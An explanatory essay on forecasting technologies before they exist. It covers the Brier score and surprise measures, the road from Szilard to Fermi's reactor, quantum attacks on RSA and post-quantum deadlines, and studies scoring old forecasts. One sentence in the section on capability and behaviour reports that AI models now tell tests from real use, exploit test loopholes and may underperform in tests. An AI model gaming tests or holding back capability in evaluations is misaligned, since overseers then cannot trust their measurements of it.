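# Forecasting transformative technologies before they appear

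## What it means to foresee a technology

Technology forecasting is the practice of predicting what new machines, materials and methods will exist, what they will do and how soon they will arrive. People have done it for more than a century, but according to the National Academies' *Existing Technology Forecasting Methodologies*, it became a discipline only after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which fields of research would matter to its armed forces. In 1945 a committee under Theodore von Kármán surveyed wartime technology for the Army Air Forces and suggested what to study next. The RAND Corporation, a research institute founded in the late 1940s, then developed more careful ways to collect expert opinions. Many companies took up forecasting during the 1960s and 1970s. Forecasters today may question experts, extend past trends, build models of cause and effect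 or write scenarios, and many combine these methods.

That account is a chapter of the National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010), a committee's study for two American defence offices. The committee valued forecasting as a way to reduce surprise and did not expect accurate pictures of the future. It considered a forecast successful if the people who used it made better decisions than they would have made without it. The quality of a decision, like the accuracy of a prediction, can be judged only in retrospect.

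### Four questions

The National Academies define a technology forecast as a prediction of the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. The definition covers at least four questions: whether a technology is possible, what it would do, when it will arrive, and what form it will take. A forecaster can answer one of them correctly and still be badly wrong about the others.

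Cold fusion turned out not to be possible. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a simple apparatus, and newspapers soon carried predictions of cheap energy. Other scientists could not make it work, so even a careful forecast of the price of cold-fusion electricity was meaningless.

The hard part of foreseeing the personal computer was predicting what people would do with it. The National Research Council dates the microcomputer to 1970, so by the middle of that decade it was clear that such a machine was possible. Yet most households saw no need for more computation than a pocket calculator offered, and many commentators called the machine a passing fad. VisiCalc, the first important spreadsheet program, then gave businesses a reason to buy personal computers. Even Xerox's managers did not foresee how their company's pioneering work on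 screens with windows and icons would combine with the personal computer to change their own document business.

The question of when a technology arrives needs more care than it usually gets, because arrival can refer to several stages. In the committee's list, someone conceives the idea, builds a laboratory prototype, finds money to develop it, sells it to a few early users and then reaches a mass market, where the technology stays until something else displaces it. Engineers worked out the fundamentals of the Internet in the 1960s, but commercial use and broad deployment took almost three more decades. Two people might therefore date the Internet's arrival to 1970 and 1995 while agreeing on all the facts.

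Photography shows that a forecaster can get a technology's form wrong even when the rest of the forecast is right. Kodak had to rebuild its business when customers switched from film to digital cameras. By 2010 camera phones outsold cameras, people had begun to post pictures online instead of printing them, and the committee thought that Kodak might have to change again. Someone who had foreseen filmless photography, and even its date, could still have expected people to take their pictures with a separate camera instead of a phone.

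### Capability, behaviour and impact

The question "What would it do?" is ambiguous, and with AI the ambiguity causes confusion. Three words help to distinguish its meanings.

A *capability* is something a technology or an AI system can do when someone tries to get it to. If a chatbot produces a working program whenever a user asks for one, it has the capability to write programs.

*Behaviour* is what an AI system tends to do, whether or not anyone asked for it. For example, a lawyer asks a chatbot for past cases on a point of law, and the chatbot includes an invented case that the lawyer didn't ask for.

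*Impact* is the effect of a technology on the world once people use it. For example, software firms might hire fewer beginners because chatbots write the simple programs.

For most of the history of forecasting, forecasters had no need for the concept of "behaviour" in this sense. A hammer has no tendencies worth predicting apart from what its owner does with it. The National Academies' definition has no item for such tendencies, but forecasts of AI systems need one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced by more than 100 experts, lists invented information, faulty code and misleading advice among the common failures of current systems. It also reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and find loopholes in the tests. Such tendencies can make measurements of capabilities unreliable, since a system may do less in a test than it could.

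A technology can also work without having the impact its promoters expected. The Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle that balances itself, worked, but it did not change how people move about cities, as its promoters had expected. Police forces and security firms found uses for it, but ordinary consumers did not. The National Research Council suggests this was partly because they thought walking or cycling was healthier. Similarly, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an AI model's results in tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice, so a correct forecast of a test score can be of little help in forecasting impact.

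### How developers make a language model

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network. It consists of layers of simple calculating units, with adjustable numbers called weights that determine how strongly one unit affects the next. Developers first gather an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and train the network to predict the next word in it. When a prediction is poor, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct next word more probable. This stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In the next stage, post-training, developers train the model further on a smaller set of chosen examples (fine-tuning) and reward it for answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify, as in mathematics. They alternate this training with tests until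 they are satisfied with the results. Then they add parts such as content filters and web search, and release the product.

The makers of a pocket calculator design each of its functions, but nobody writes rules telling a language model how to translate a letter or correct a program. Its developers choose the text, the size of the network and the rewards, and training sets the weights. They do aim at some abilities, for example by rewarding correct mathematics, but they learn what the finished model can do largely by trying it.

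*Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) notes that many people did not expect that training a language model to predict the next word would enable it to master syntax, write working computer code, recall facts and imitate any writing style. Researchers also disagree about "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models, present in larger ones, and supposedly impossible to predict by extrapolating from the smaller models.

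### A measure of surprise

"Unexpected" can mean anything from mildly unlikely to unthinkable, and information theory supplies a number for it. If a forecaster gave an outcome the probability *p*, and the outcome then happens, the forecaster's surprise is

surprise = −log₂ *p*

The unit is the bit. An outcome that the forecaster thought certain carries no surprise, and each halving of the probability adds one bit.

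Suppose that in January two chemists, Ada and Ben, estimate the probability that some laboratory will demonstrate, before the end of the year, a car battery that charges fully in one minute. Ada says 1 in 2 and Ben says 1 in 32. In October a laboratory does it. Ada's surprise is −log₂(1/2), or 1 bit. Ben's is −log₂(1/32), or 5 bits, the same as if he had called five tosses of a fair coin and got all five wrong. If Ben had said the battery was impossible and given it a probability of zero, his surprise would have been infinite, which is a good reason to assign zero only to contradictions.

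If December had passed without a battery, Ada would again have had 1 bit of surprise, because she also gave that outcome a probability of 1 in 2. Ben would have had about 0.05 bits. A forecaster who gives low probabilities to unlikely-sounding technologies therefore has very little surprise in most years and a great deal in a few.

It would be unfair to call Ben a bad forecaster because of one battery. Someone who gives each of 32 developments a probability of 1 in 32 should expect about one of them to happen. If none happens across many such lists, the probabilities were too high. Judging Ben requires a series of forecasts and a way to score them together.

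### The Brier score

The standard way comes from the weather service. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was looking for a scoring system that would not tempt forecasters to say something other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that now bears his name. In its usual modern form, for events that either happen or do not, it is

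Brier score = (1/*n*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *xᵢ*)²

Here *n* is the number of forecasts, *pᵢ* is the probability given in forecast *i*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is the average squared difference between *pᵢ* and *xᵢ*, so lower is better. Forecasts made with complete certainty score 0 if they are all right and 1 if they are all wrong. Someone who answers "50%" to everything scores 0.25 whatever happens.

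Brier scored ten real forecasts of rain, which fell on three of the ten occasions. His original formula counts the errors on "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it gives twice the score of the modern version, under which the forecaster scored 0.095. Someone who knew in advance only that rain would fall three times in ten could have said "30%" each time and received a worse score of 0.21. The difference between the two scores measures the forecaster's skill at telling wet occasions from dry ones.

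A little algebra shows why the score rewards honesty. Suppose that a forecaster believes the chance of rain to be *q* but announces *p*. The score she should expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

She cannot change the last term, which depends only on how uncertain she is. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the penalty for announcing a probability other than the one she believes, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. If she believes 70% but says 100% to sound decisive, her expected score rises from 0.21 to 0.30.

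Honest forecasters can still be wrong about how much they know. Brier compared the probabilities stated in 85 rain forecasts with whether it rained. It rained more often when the stated probability was higher, but only about half the time when the forecast put the chance at 80% or above. He recommended that the forecaster adjust his probability scale.

The Brier score barely distinguishes between low probabilities, which is a weakness when studying new technology. If one person gives an event a probability of 1 in 32, another gives it 1 in 1,000, and the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.94 and 1.00, while their surprise is 5 bits and about 10 bits. Cases are also much scarcer than in weather forecasting, where a new result arrives every day, because a particular technology is invented only once.

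### Whose surprise it is

Both formulas start from a probability that a person gave, and two people can give different probabilities for the same event, as Ada and Ben did. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on reasoning and AI, makes the point in an essay on Read the Sequences, a site that collects his work: "Surprise exists in the map, not in the territory." The map is a person's picture of the world, and the territory is the world. Yudkowsky argues that if the facts surprise someone, the fault is in their picture, and they should look for a better one.

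"Nobody saw it coming" is a claim about people, and it can be checked only against what they wrote beforehand. Whether the technology came suddenly is a separate question, and Krakauer and colleagues list a capability's discontinuous growth separately from its unexpectedness to a human observer. A solar eclipse is sudden, but astronomers predict its time to the second, while a slow change can be visible for years and still surprise almost everyone. The National Research Council combines suddenness and surprise when it defines a disruptive technology as one that triggers "sudden and unexpected effects". Taken literally, this definition makes the same technology disruptive for someone who didn't expect it and much less so for someone who did.

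One correct forecast does not prove that an event was foreseeable, because among thousands of people who guess about the future, some will be right by luck. Foresight rests on *prior evidence*, which is anything known before the event that should have changed how likely a careful person thought it. Ada may have based her forecast on a measurement from her own laboratory, or only on her enthusiasm for batteries.

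### The two questions

The examples above raise two questions about technologies that could change a great deal, including AI. When a new system does something that most observers thought unlikely, was there earlier evidence that could have led someone to give it a higher probability? And could others have recognised that evidence at the time?

How much evidence one can fairly demand before acting on a warning about a future technology depends partly on how much evidence could exist beforehand. Someone who warns about a machine that does not exist yet cannot point to harm it has caused. Those who would bear the burden of precautions can reply that many warnings come to nothing, and ask why this one deserves money or a law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this difficulty for governments the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may be useless or harmful, but acting late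 may mean acting after the damage is done.

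## What theory can show before a device exists

Laws that physicists have already tested on other things can provide evidence about a machine that nobody has built. These laws imply that if someone arranges matter in a certain way, it will behave in a certain way. Engineers reason like this when they calculate that a planned bridge will carry a train, but a new bridge resembles thousands of older ones. With nuclear energy, people reasoned this way about a device unlike any before it, and the surviving papers show how much they could work out at each date.

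### From moonshine to fission

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the discoverer of the atomic nucleus, spoke about splitting atoms to the British Association for the Advancement of Science. Physicists knew that nuclei contain enormous energy, and they could break up light nuclei by firing protons at them. But most of the protons missed, so the experiments consumed far more energy than they released. *Splitting of the Atom* (1933), in New Zealand's Otago Daily Times, reported that experiments had shown the hope of a great release of energy to be "moonshine". In the narrower wording that historians quote, Rutherford applied the word to anyone who claimed that people could use atomic energy with the means and knowledge of the time, which nobody could do in 1933.

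Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. According to *Anniversary* (Adams, 2013), his answer came to him at a street corner near Russell Square on the afternoon of 12 September, the day after the speech. Szilard was thinking about the neutron, which James Chadwick had identified the year before. It has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. If some element released energy and two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could produce four, and the four could produce eight. Szilard could predict that such a chain reaction would release nuclear energy on an industrial scale, but he didn't know whether it was possible, because he knew of no element that behaved this way.

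Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and tried to find an element that would sustain one. Beryllium and indium both failed, and in December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent, that it no longer seemed worth keeping. Adams writes that the concept worked the first time anyone tried it, in 1942, but this account leaves out Szilard's years of failure.

In the same month as Szilard's letter, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. Barium is much lighter than uranium, and no one had explained its presence until Lise Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch concluded that the uranium nucleus had split in two. They calculated that each split, or fission, releases about 200 million electronvolts, some fifty million times the energy a carbon atom gives off when it burns.

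Szilard now had a candidate element, but nobody had yet measured whether a splitting uranium nucleus releases new neutrons. Enrico Fermi, then the leading experimenter on neutrons, thought it unlikely. Szilard later recalled that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" and, when their colleague Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. An outcome with a probability of one in ten has a surprise of −log₂(0.1), or about 3.3 bits, so Fermi's estimate was not a serious error. Within weeks, groups in New York and Paris had found that each fission releases two or three neutrons.

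### The multiplication factor

Two or three neutrons per fission do not guarantee a chain reaction. Some neutrons escape through the surface of the material, and others disappear into nuclei that do not split. What matters is the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If there are *N*₀ fissions in one generation, then *n* generations later there are

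*N* = *N*₀ × *k*ⁿ

A two per cent difference in *k*, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes, can determine whether a lump of material could be a source of power. Suppose the reaction starts with 1,000 fissions. After 1,000 generations, a *k* of 0.99 gives an expected 0.04 fissions, so the reaction has almost certainly died out. A *k* of exactly 1 still gives 1,000, and a *k* of 1.01 gives about 21 million.

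The formula for a chain reaction is simple arithmetic, and any physicist could have written it down in 1933. But the value of *k*, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, had to be measured for a real arrangement of uranium. In the spring of 1939, physicists could state the exact condition under which a nuclear reactor was possible, but they did not know whether ordinary uranium could meet it and had no basis for predicting when a reactor would be built.

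### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

Whether a bomb was possible was a separate question. The Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls* says people generally believed that a chain reaction would need tons of uranium, which nobody had, but that nobody had done the calculation. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum*, Peierls, a German-born physicist in Birmingham, published a theory of the critical mass (the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction) in the autumn of 1939. He put no numbers into his formulas because physicists knew the relevant quantities only roughly. Around February 1940 Frisch, who had also moved to Birmingham, asked him what would happen in a large piece of pure uranium-235, the rare light form of the metal. Their rough estimates alarmed them.

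*Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* described radioactive fallout and nuclear deterrence five years before the first nuclear explosion. In the non-technical part, meant for officials, Frisch and Peierls (1940) described a weapon as powerful as 1,000 tons of dynamite that would destroy the centre of a big city. They wrote that wind would spread radioactive material that would kill people miles away, and that no shelter could protect a population on a large scale. They thought the bomb probably could not be used without killing many civilians, which might make it unsuitable for Britain, and that the best reply to a German bomb would be the threat of a similar one.

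Frisch and Peierls acknowledged that nobody had done a direct experiment, but wrote that most of their conclusions followed from well-established nuclear physics. The exception was the critical size, about a pound, which depended on theoretical ideas that nobody had confirmed. They proposed settling it by separating a small amount of the uranium and taking measurements, and warned that a larger critical size would make the bomb harder to build. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) rechecked the work and found their figure far too low but their analysis fundamentally sound.

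Frisch and Peierls had good answers about whether a bomb was possible and what it would do, but they did much worse on practical matters. They thought that separating enough uranium might take several months in the best circumstances, that the cost was certainly not prohibitive, and that the plant need not be large enough to attract attention. The American separation plants at Oak Ridge employed tens of thousands of people and took years to deliver enough uranium for a bomb. The first bomb, tested in July 1945, was more than twenty times as powerful as the one described in their memorandum.

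Szilard's 1939 warning to the American government also lacked a timeline. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, an online supplement to a book about the dangers of AI, points out that he could not have told officials that a bomb would be ready to test in six years, though that information would have been valuable.

### The first reactor

Fermi, meanwhile, set out to measure *k*. His team stacked graphite and uranium into piles too small to sustain a reaction and counted the neutrons inside them. In 1941 the results implied a *k* of about 0.87 even for a pile of unlimited size. Purer materials and better arrangements raised *k*, and by the summer of 1942 the team had a design with an estimated *k* slightly above 1. When they built the full-sized pile under a Chicago grandstand, they had good reason to expect it to work. Albert Wattenberg, a member of the team, calls the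 demonstration a "quantitative experiment" in *The Birth of the Nuclear Age* (1993).

On 2 December 1942, the multiplication factor *k* in Fermi's reactor reached about 1.0006. At that value, the number of fissions doubles every 1,156 generations. This took roughly two minutes because a small share of the neutrons emerge seconds late and slow the reaction, so Fermi had ample time to stop it. Rutherford had dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" nine years earlier. Predicting when a reactor would work had become possible only in the previous few months, after experiments with small piles provided the missing number.

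### A computer that does not exist yet

The security of the internet now depends on a similar argument. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method for breaking the most common kinds of encryption with a quantum computer. As of 2026, no machine can do this.

One of those kinds, RSA, relies on the fact that multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, while recovering them from the product is very hard. In RSA-2048, the product has 2,048 binary digits, or about 617 decimal digits. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) puts the best known attack with ordinary computers at about 2¹¹² operations. A machine that performs a billion billion operations per second would need about 160 million years to complete it.

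Shor's method turns factoring into the search for a repeating pattern. To factor 15, for example, one can choose 7 and divide its successive powers by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13 and 1, and then they repeat, so the pattern has length four. Raising 7 to half that length gives 7² = 49. The numbers on either side of 49, which are 48 and 50, share the prime factors 3 and 5, respectively, with 15. Some choices fail, and then one picks another number. For a number with 617 digits, the pattern is far too long for an ordinary computer to find. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1. It can process a vast number of powers in one combined state, and interference between the parts of that state then makes a measurement likely to reveal the pattern's length.

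Shor's algorithm is mathematics, so a proof can settle whether it is correct. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) states the attack on RSA-2048 as a formal theorem, with an explicit chance of success and a count of the resources, in a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Frisch and Peierls had nothing as firm for the critical size of a uranium bomb. But the theorem concerns an ideal machine, and real qubits make errors. In *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026), Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues say the attack needs billions of error-free operations, whereas a machine without error correction can manage thousands.

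Error correction spreads one reliable "logical" qubit over many unreliable physical ones. Like a chain reaction, it has a threshold, in this case a failure rate for physical operations. Below that rate, adding qubits makes the logical qubit more reliable, and above it, adding qubits makes it less reliable. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) lists Google's 105-qubit Willow chip as operating below the threshold. Such chips correspond to Fermi's small piles, though the step from them to a full machine is much larger than Fermi's was.

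Estimates of the number of physical qubits a quantum computer would need to break RSA-2048 have fallen fast. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated 20 million. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) cut that to under a million. He saw no way to reduce it another tenfold without changing his assumptions about the hardware, which other researchers then did. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) covers machines that use single atoms as qubits, and gives figures for RSA-2048 of about 67,000 or 102,000, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel. In October 2026 Pappalardo and colleagues estimated that 22,593 "cat qubits", superconducting circuits that resist one of the two main kinds of error, could break RSA-2048 in 3.14 days.

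That last number is somewhat doubtful because it assumes qubits that go about a hundred years without an accidental flip between 0 and 1, far longer than any measured so far. If flips happen about once an hour, the estimate doubles to 45,000. Another reason for doubt is that nine of the ten authors work for Alice & Bob, which develops cat qubits. Still, much of the fall in estimates since 2019 came from better algorithms, which don't depend on any particular company's hardware.

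Elliptic-curve encryption, the other common kind, looks weaker still. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate that fewer than 500,000 superconducting qubits could break a 256-bit key in minutes. They withheld the circuits to prevent misuse, but published a cryptographic proof that lets others verify the resource count without seeing the design. The largest machines listed in *Quantum Horizon* have 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, and the best demonstrations of logical qubits reach about a hundred.

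### Deadlines without a date

Governments began preparing before a quantum computer could break current encryption. In August 2024 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) finished its first three standards for "post-quantum" cryptography, which should resist both quantum and ordinary computers. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order (Federal Register, 2026) that sets deadlines for protecting agencies' most important systems. Agencies must replace the methods by which computers agree on secret keys by the end of 2030, and digital signatures by the end of 2031. The earlier American goal was to remove as much of the risk as feasible by 2035.

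NIST published its final timetable in October 2026, in Moody, Perlner and colleagues' *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2026). MeriTalk's *NIST Finalizes Post-Quantum Road Map as Agencies Face 2030 Deadlines* explains that anyone who uses the vulnerable methods after 2030 must accept some risk, and that NIST's standards will no longer allow those methods for protecting data after 2035. Coker's *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines* (2026) reports milestones between 2028 and 2030 for critical government systems in Canada, Australia, Japan and the UK, and a 2029 target for full migration at Google, Microsoft and Cloudflare. The European Union wants critical infrastructure to finish by 2030.

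None of these deadlines rests on a known arrival date, and FedScoop's *Agencies have four months to finalize quantum-ready migration plans* calls the exact date impossible to predict. Officials can still plan, because they know how long a change of cryptography takes and how long their messages must stay secret. NIST says that past changes took 10 to 20 years from the standard to full use. At that pace, a change counted from 2024 would finish between 2034 and 2044. An adversary can also copy encrypted messages today and read them later, so a message from 2026 that must stay secret for twenty years is in danger from any machine that arrives before 2046. Gidney doesn't expect a sufficiently large machine by 2030, but he supports the 2030 and 2035 dates because he prefers "security to not be contingent on progress being slow".

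The theory showing that a quantum computer could break existing encryption doesn't prove that the replacements are secure. In 2022, two researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium broke SIKE, a candidate for one of the new standards. According to Techzine's *Should post-quantum encryption be implemented years earlier?*, it took them 62 minutes on an ordinary computer. Cryptographers trust the surviving methods because many people have tried and failed to break them, which is weaker evidence than a proof.

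### Wilbur Wright's fifty years

The two cases so far make the method look better than it is, because people remember the theoretical arguments that worked. The Wright brothers are the usual example of how badly even insiders can judge dates. In the familiar version, Wilbur told Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. Yudkowsky uses this example, together with Fermi, in an argument about when to prepare for AI.

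Wilbur himself told the story in a speech to the Aéro-Club de France in November 1908, and added that he had distrusted his own predictions ever since. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the figure as "a thousand years" instead, without citing a source. That version appears in Fred Kelly's biography *The Wright Brothers* (1943), which Orville authorised. Both accounts are recollections from years later, and the number probably reflected a tired man's discouragement on his way home more than a considered forecast.

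The brothers had reason to be discouraged, because their 1901 glider lifted much less than the standard calculation predicted. The calculation used a constant for the pressure of moving air, which engineers had taken to be 0.005 since the eighteenth century. The Wrights' measurements pointed to about 0.0033, so the old value overstated the lift by half. That autumn they also built a small wind tunnel and tested their own wing shapes. As with *k*, the formula was fine, but a number in it was missing or wrong. Birds had already shown that flight was possible, but when people would achieve it depended on measurements that Wilbur had not yet made when he despaired.

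A *New York Times* editorial of October 1903 made a poorer kind of forecast. It reasoned from how long evolution takes to give a bird wings, and concluded that mathematicians and mechanics might need one to ten million years to build a flying machine. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later.

### Permitted by theory, still missing

Overoptimistic forecasts are just as easy to find. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, powers the sun, and the hydrogen bomb of 1952 showed that people could release its energy on Earth. In the 1950s the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a fusion power station would need. The fuel must be very hot, and its density multiplied by the time it holds its heat must exceed about 10²⁰ particle-seconds per cubic metre for the easiest fuel. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told a United Nations conference in Geneva that a way to control fusion would be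 found within two decades.

No controlled fusion experiment released more energy than its lasers delivered to the target until December 2022, when the lasers of the National Ignition Facility in California delivered 2.05 megajoules to a small target holding the fuel and the fusion reactions released 3.15. The lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, and no power station yet sells electricity from fusion. Lawson's condition was correct, but the early forecasters didn't know how hot fuel behaves as it approaches that condition, and physicists discovered new ways for the heat to escape with each larger machine. Small fusion machines were a bad guide to large ones, unlike Fermi's small piles, which had been a good guide to the large one.

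Experts disagreed about what theory permits for molecular assemblers. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described machines the size of large molecules that would build almost any stable structure, including copies of themselves, by holding reactive molecules in exact positions. He argued that living cells prove the principle, because their ribosomes already assemble proteins piece by piece. He added detailed calculations in *Nanosystems* (1992).

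Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, objected to Drexler's assembler in *Scientific American* in 2001. He argued that a chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need several "fingers" to control them all, and fingers made of atoms would be too fat to fit. They would also be sticky, so an atom might bond to one and not come off. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes work without them. Smalley answered that enzymes work in water, where they can make wood and flesh but not steel or silicon chips.

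Smalley's argument does not refute Drexler's design, because the fingers it assumes were largely Smalley's own invention. But the ribosome shows only that machines can build proteins, and Drexler had promised machines that could build almost anything. The National Research Council concluded in *A Matter of Size* (2006) that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, the error rates or the speed that such systems might reach. Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and the disagreement about whether anyone could has hardly changed since Drexler and Smalley debated it. Frisch and Peierls could name one uncertain number and an experiment to measure it, whereas assemblers involved dozens of unknown numbers, and no single experiment would have persuaded both Drexler and Smalley.

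### Popper, MacIntyre and the wheel

Some philosophers think inventions are hard to forecast for logical reasons. Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the growth of knowledge strongly influences human history, and that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a scientist could predict next year's discovery in full, she would already have made it. Popper concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. He did accept that we can predict what will happen if certain circumstances arise.

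In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre uses a Stone Age example to show how predicting an invention can require inventing it. Someone predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years, and his companion asks what a wheel is. By describing the rim, spokes and axle, he has already invented it, so nobody can predict its invention any more.

MacIntyre's argument holds for a device that nobody has yet imagined, but only if the forecast has to describe how the device works. His forecaster could have said that someone would find a way for one man to move a load that now takes ten. That would have predicted what the wheel does without inventing it. People talked about flying machines in this way for centuries. Such a forecast isn't contradictory, though it is vague and needs some evidence.

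The argument is also much weaker once somebody has had the idea. Szilard described the chain reaction nine years before Fermi produced one, and Shor described his attack at least thirty-two years before any machine could carry it out. From then on, other people could use existing laws and measurements to work out whether the thing was possible and what it would do. Popper's exception for conditional predictions covers this kind of reasoning.

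Popper's argument does apply to predicting when a technology will arrive, because the date often depends on discoveries that nobody has made. In 1934 Szilard could not have predicted when fission would be discovered, because he did not know of it. The argument also applies to a technology's form, which can depend on many small inventions that come late. A cryptographer in 2019 could not have listed the tricks that would reduce the number of qubits needed from 20 million to 22,593, because she would have had to invent them first. She could still have given a good probability that the number would fall, because it had been falling for years.

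## The record of old forecasts and of sudden jumps

Famous successes, such as Szilard anticipating the nuclear chain reaction, cannot show how often foresight succeeds. A fairer test is to count how many forecasts came true in a long list of old ones, famous or not. Researchers have done this several times, and the share that came true ranged from 14% to 76%, in large part because they used different rules for counting.

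### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist and co-founder of the Hudson Institute, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, one of the best-known works of professional futurology. It lists one hundred technical innovations they thought "very likely" before the end of the century. After the century ended, Albright revisited the list in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002).

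Albright asked eight experts from industry and universities to rate each forecast from 1 to 5. A 1 was for a remarkable prediction that had come true, a 3 for one that might still happen, and a 5 for one that made the judges wonder what the forecasters had been thinking. He counted a forecast as right if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45% were. The judges gave good ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts to people's homes. They gave some of their worst ratings to human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives.

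About 80% of the forecasts about computing and communication were right, compared with less than 50% of those in other fields. Albright's explanation is that by 1967 computers and communication equipment had been getting better and cheaper for years, so Kahn and Wiener could follow a steady trend.

Whether 45% is a good result depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that they said they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates on their list. They also printed a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would have accepted odds of up to five to one, or a probability of 83%. They must have thought the hundred innovations on the main list were more likely than that. If they had given each a probability of 90%, their Brier score would have been 0.45, much worse than the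 0.25 they would have scored by giving each 50%. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident, though he admits that their wording allows a milder reading.

### What counts as a success

Albright's judges decided for themselves what a good prediction was. *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) applied a fixed rule to about 300 forecasts. Each forecast named a year, and it succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of that year. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event came between 1997 and 2003. The success rate was 38 to 39% for forecasts of up to ten years and 14% for longer ones. Events came early about as often as they came late.

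Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, later applied the same rule to forecasts of ten years or more. Her *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (2018) covers 769 forecasts from 16 reports, most of them written between 1964 and 1983. The subjects included population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Her team could establish the outcomes of 435 forecasts, of which 152 (35%) had succeeded. Among technology forecasts alone, 37% succeeded. Unlike Fye and colleagues, Mullins found no decline in success at longer ranges. Ten-year forecasts succeeded 34% of the time, and those of more than twenty years 36%. The rule may have helped the longer forecasts, since it gives a thirty-year forecast a window eighteen years wide.

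Mullins also compared methods and found that forecasts that extended measured trends succeeded 48% of the time, while those from expert opinion succeeded only 16% of the time. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND report, so the 16% measures that report as much as it measures expert forecasting in general. Some of the report's forecasts were also odd. One was that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the American army had introduced such a weapon, the bazooka, in 1942.

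Her evidence that every method beat an uninformed guess is weak. She tested whether any method was clearly worse than guessing, found none that was, and concluded that all of them were better. But she estimated that random guesses would succeed 21% of the time, and expert opinion succeeded 17% of the time in the sample she used for this test.

The most favourable result comes from the US Army. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, collected 81 predictions for 2020 from works of the 1990s, including a think-tank report, a magazine article and a thriller by an Army intelligence officer. They left out predictions too vague to judge. Ten senior Army scientists made 637 assessments, and the average score was 0.76. They usually gave 0 for "not true at all" or 1 for "entirely true", with fractions for partial successes. A prediction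 was entirely true if, by 2020, someone in any technologically developed country had built and tested a complete system, offered one for sale or used one, even experimentally.

This rule is much looser than the one Fye and colleagues used. Suppose a forecaster predicted in 1996 that a weapon would exist in 2020, and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would count that as a complete success, but it fails the 30% rule because the weapon came 15 years early and the rule allows only about seven (30% of 24 years). Fye and colleagues also left out forecasts of more than twenty years, the only kind Kott and Perconti studied. The gap between 14% and 76% therefore doesn't mean that military forecasters are five times as good as other people.

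In their paper, Kott and Perconti also report that 81% of predictions pass if they need only a score of 0.5, and 89% pass if they need only to have pointed to a promising line of research that is still active. The second standard would also count a 1955 forecast of fusion power within twenty years as correct.

### How much the scores can tell

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned the Mullins study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, to learn how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He came to think that old forecasts could teach him very little, and he advises against drawing any major conclusion from the study.

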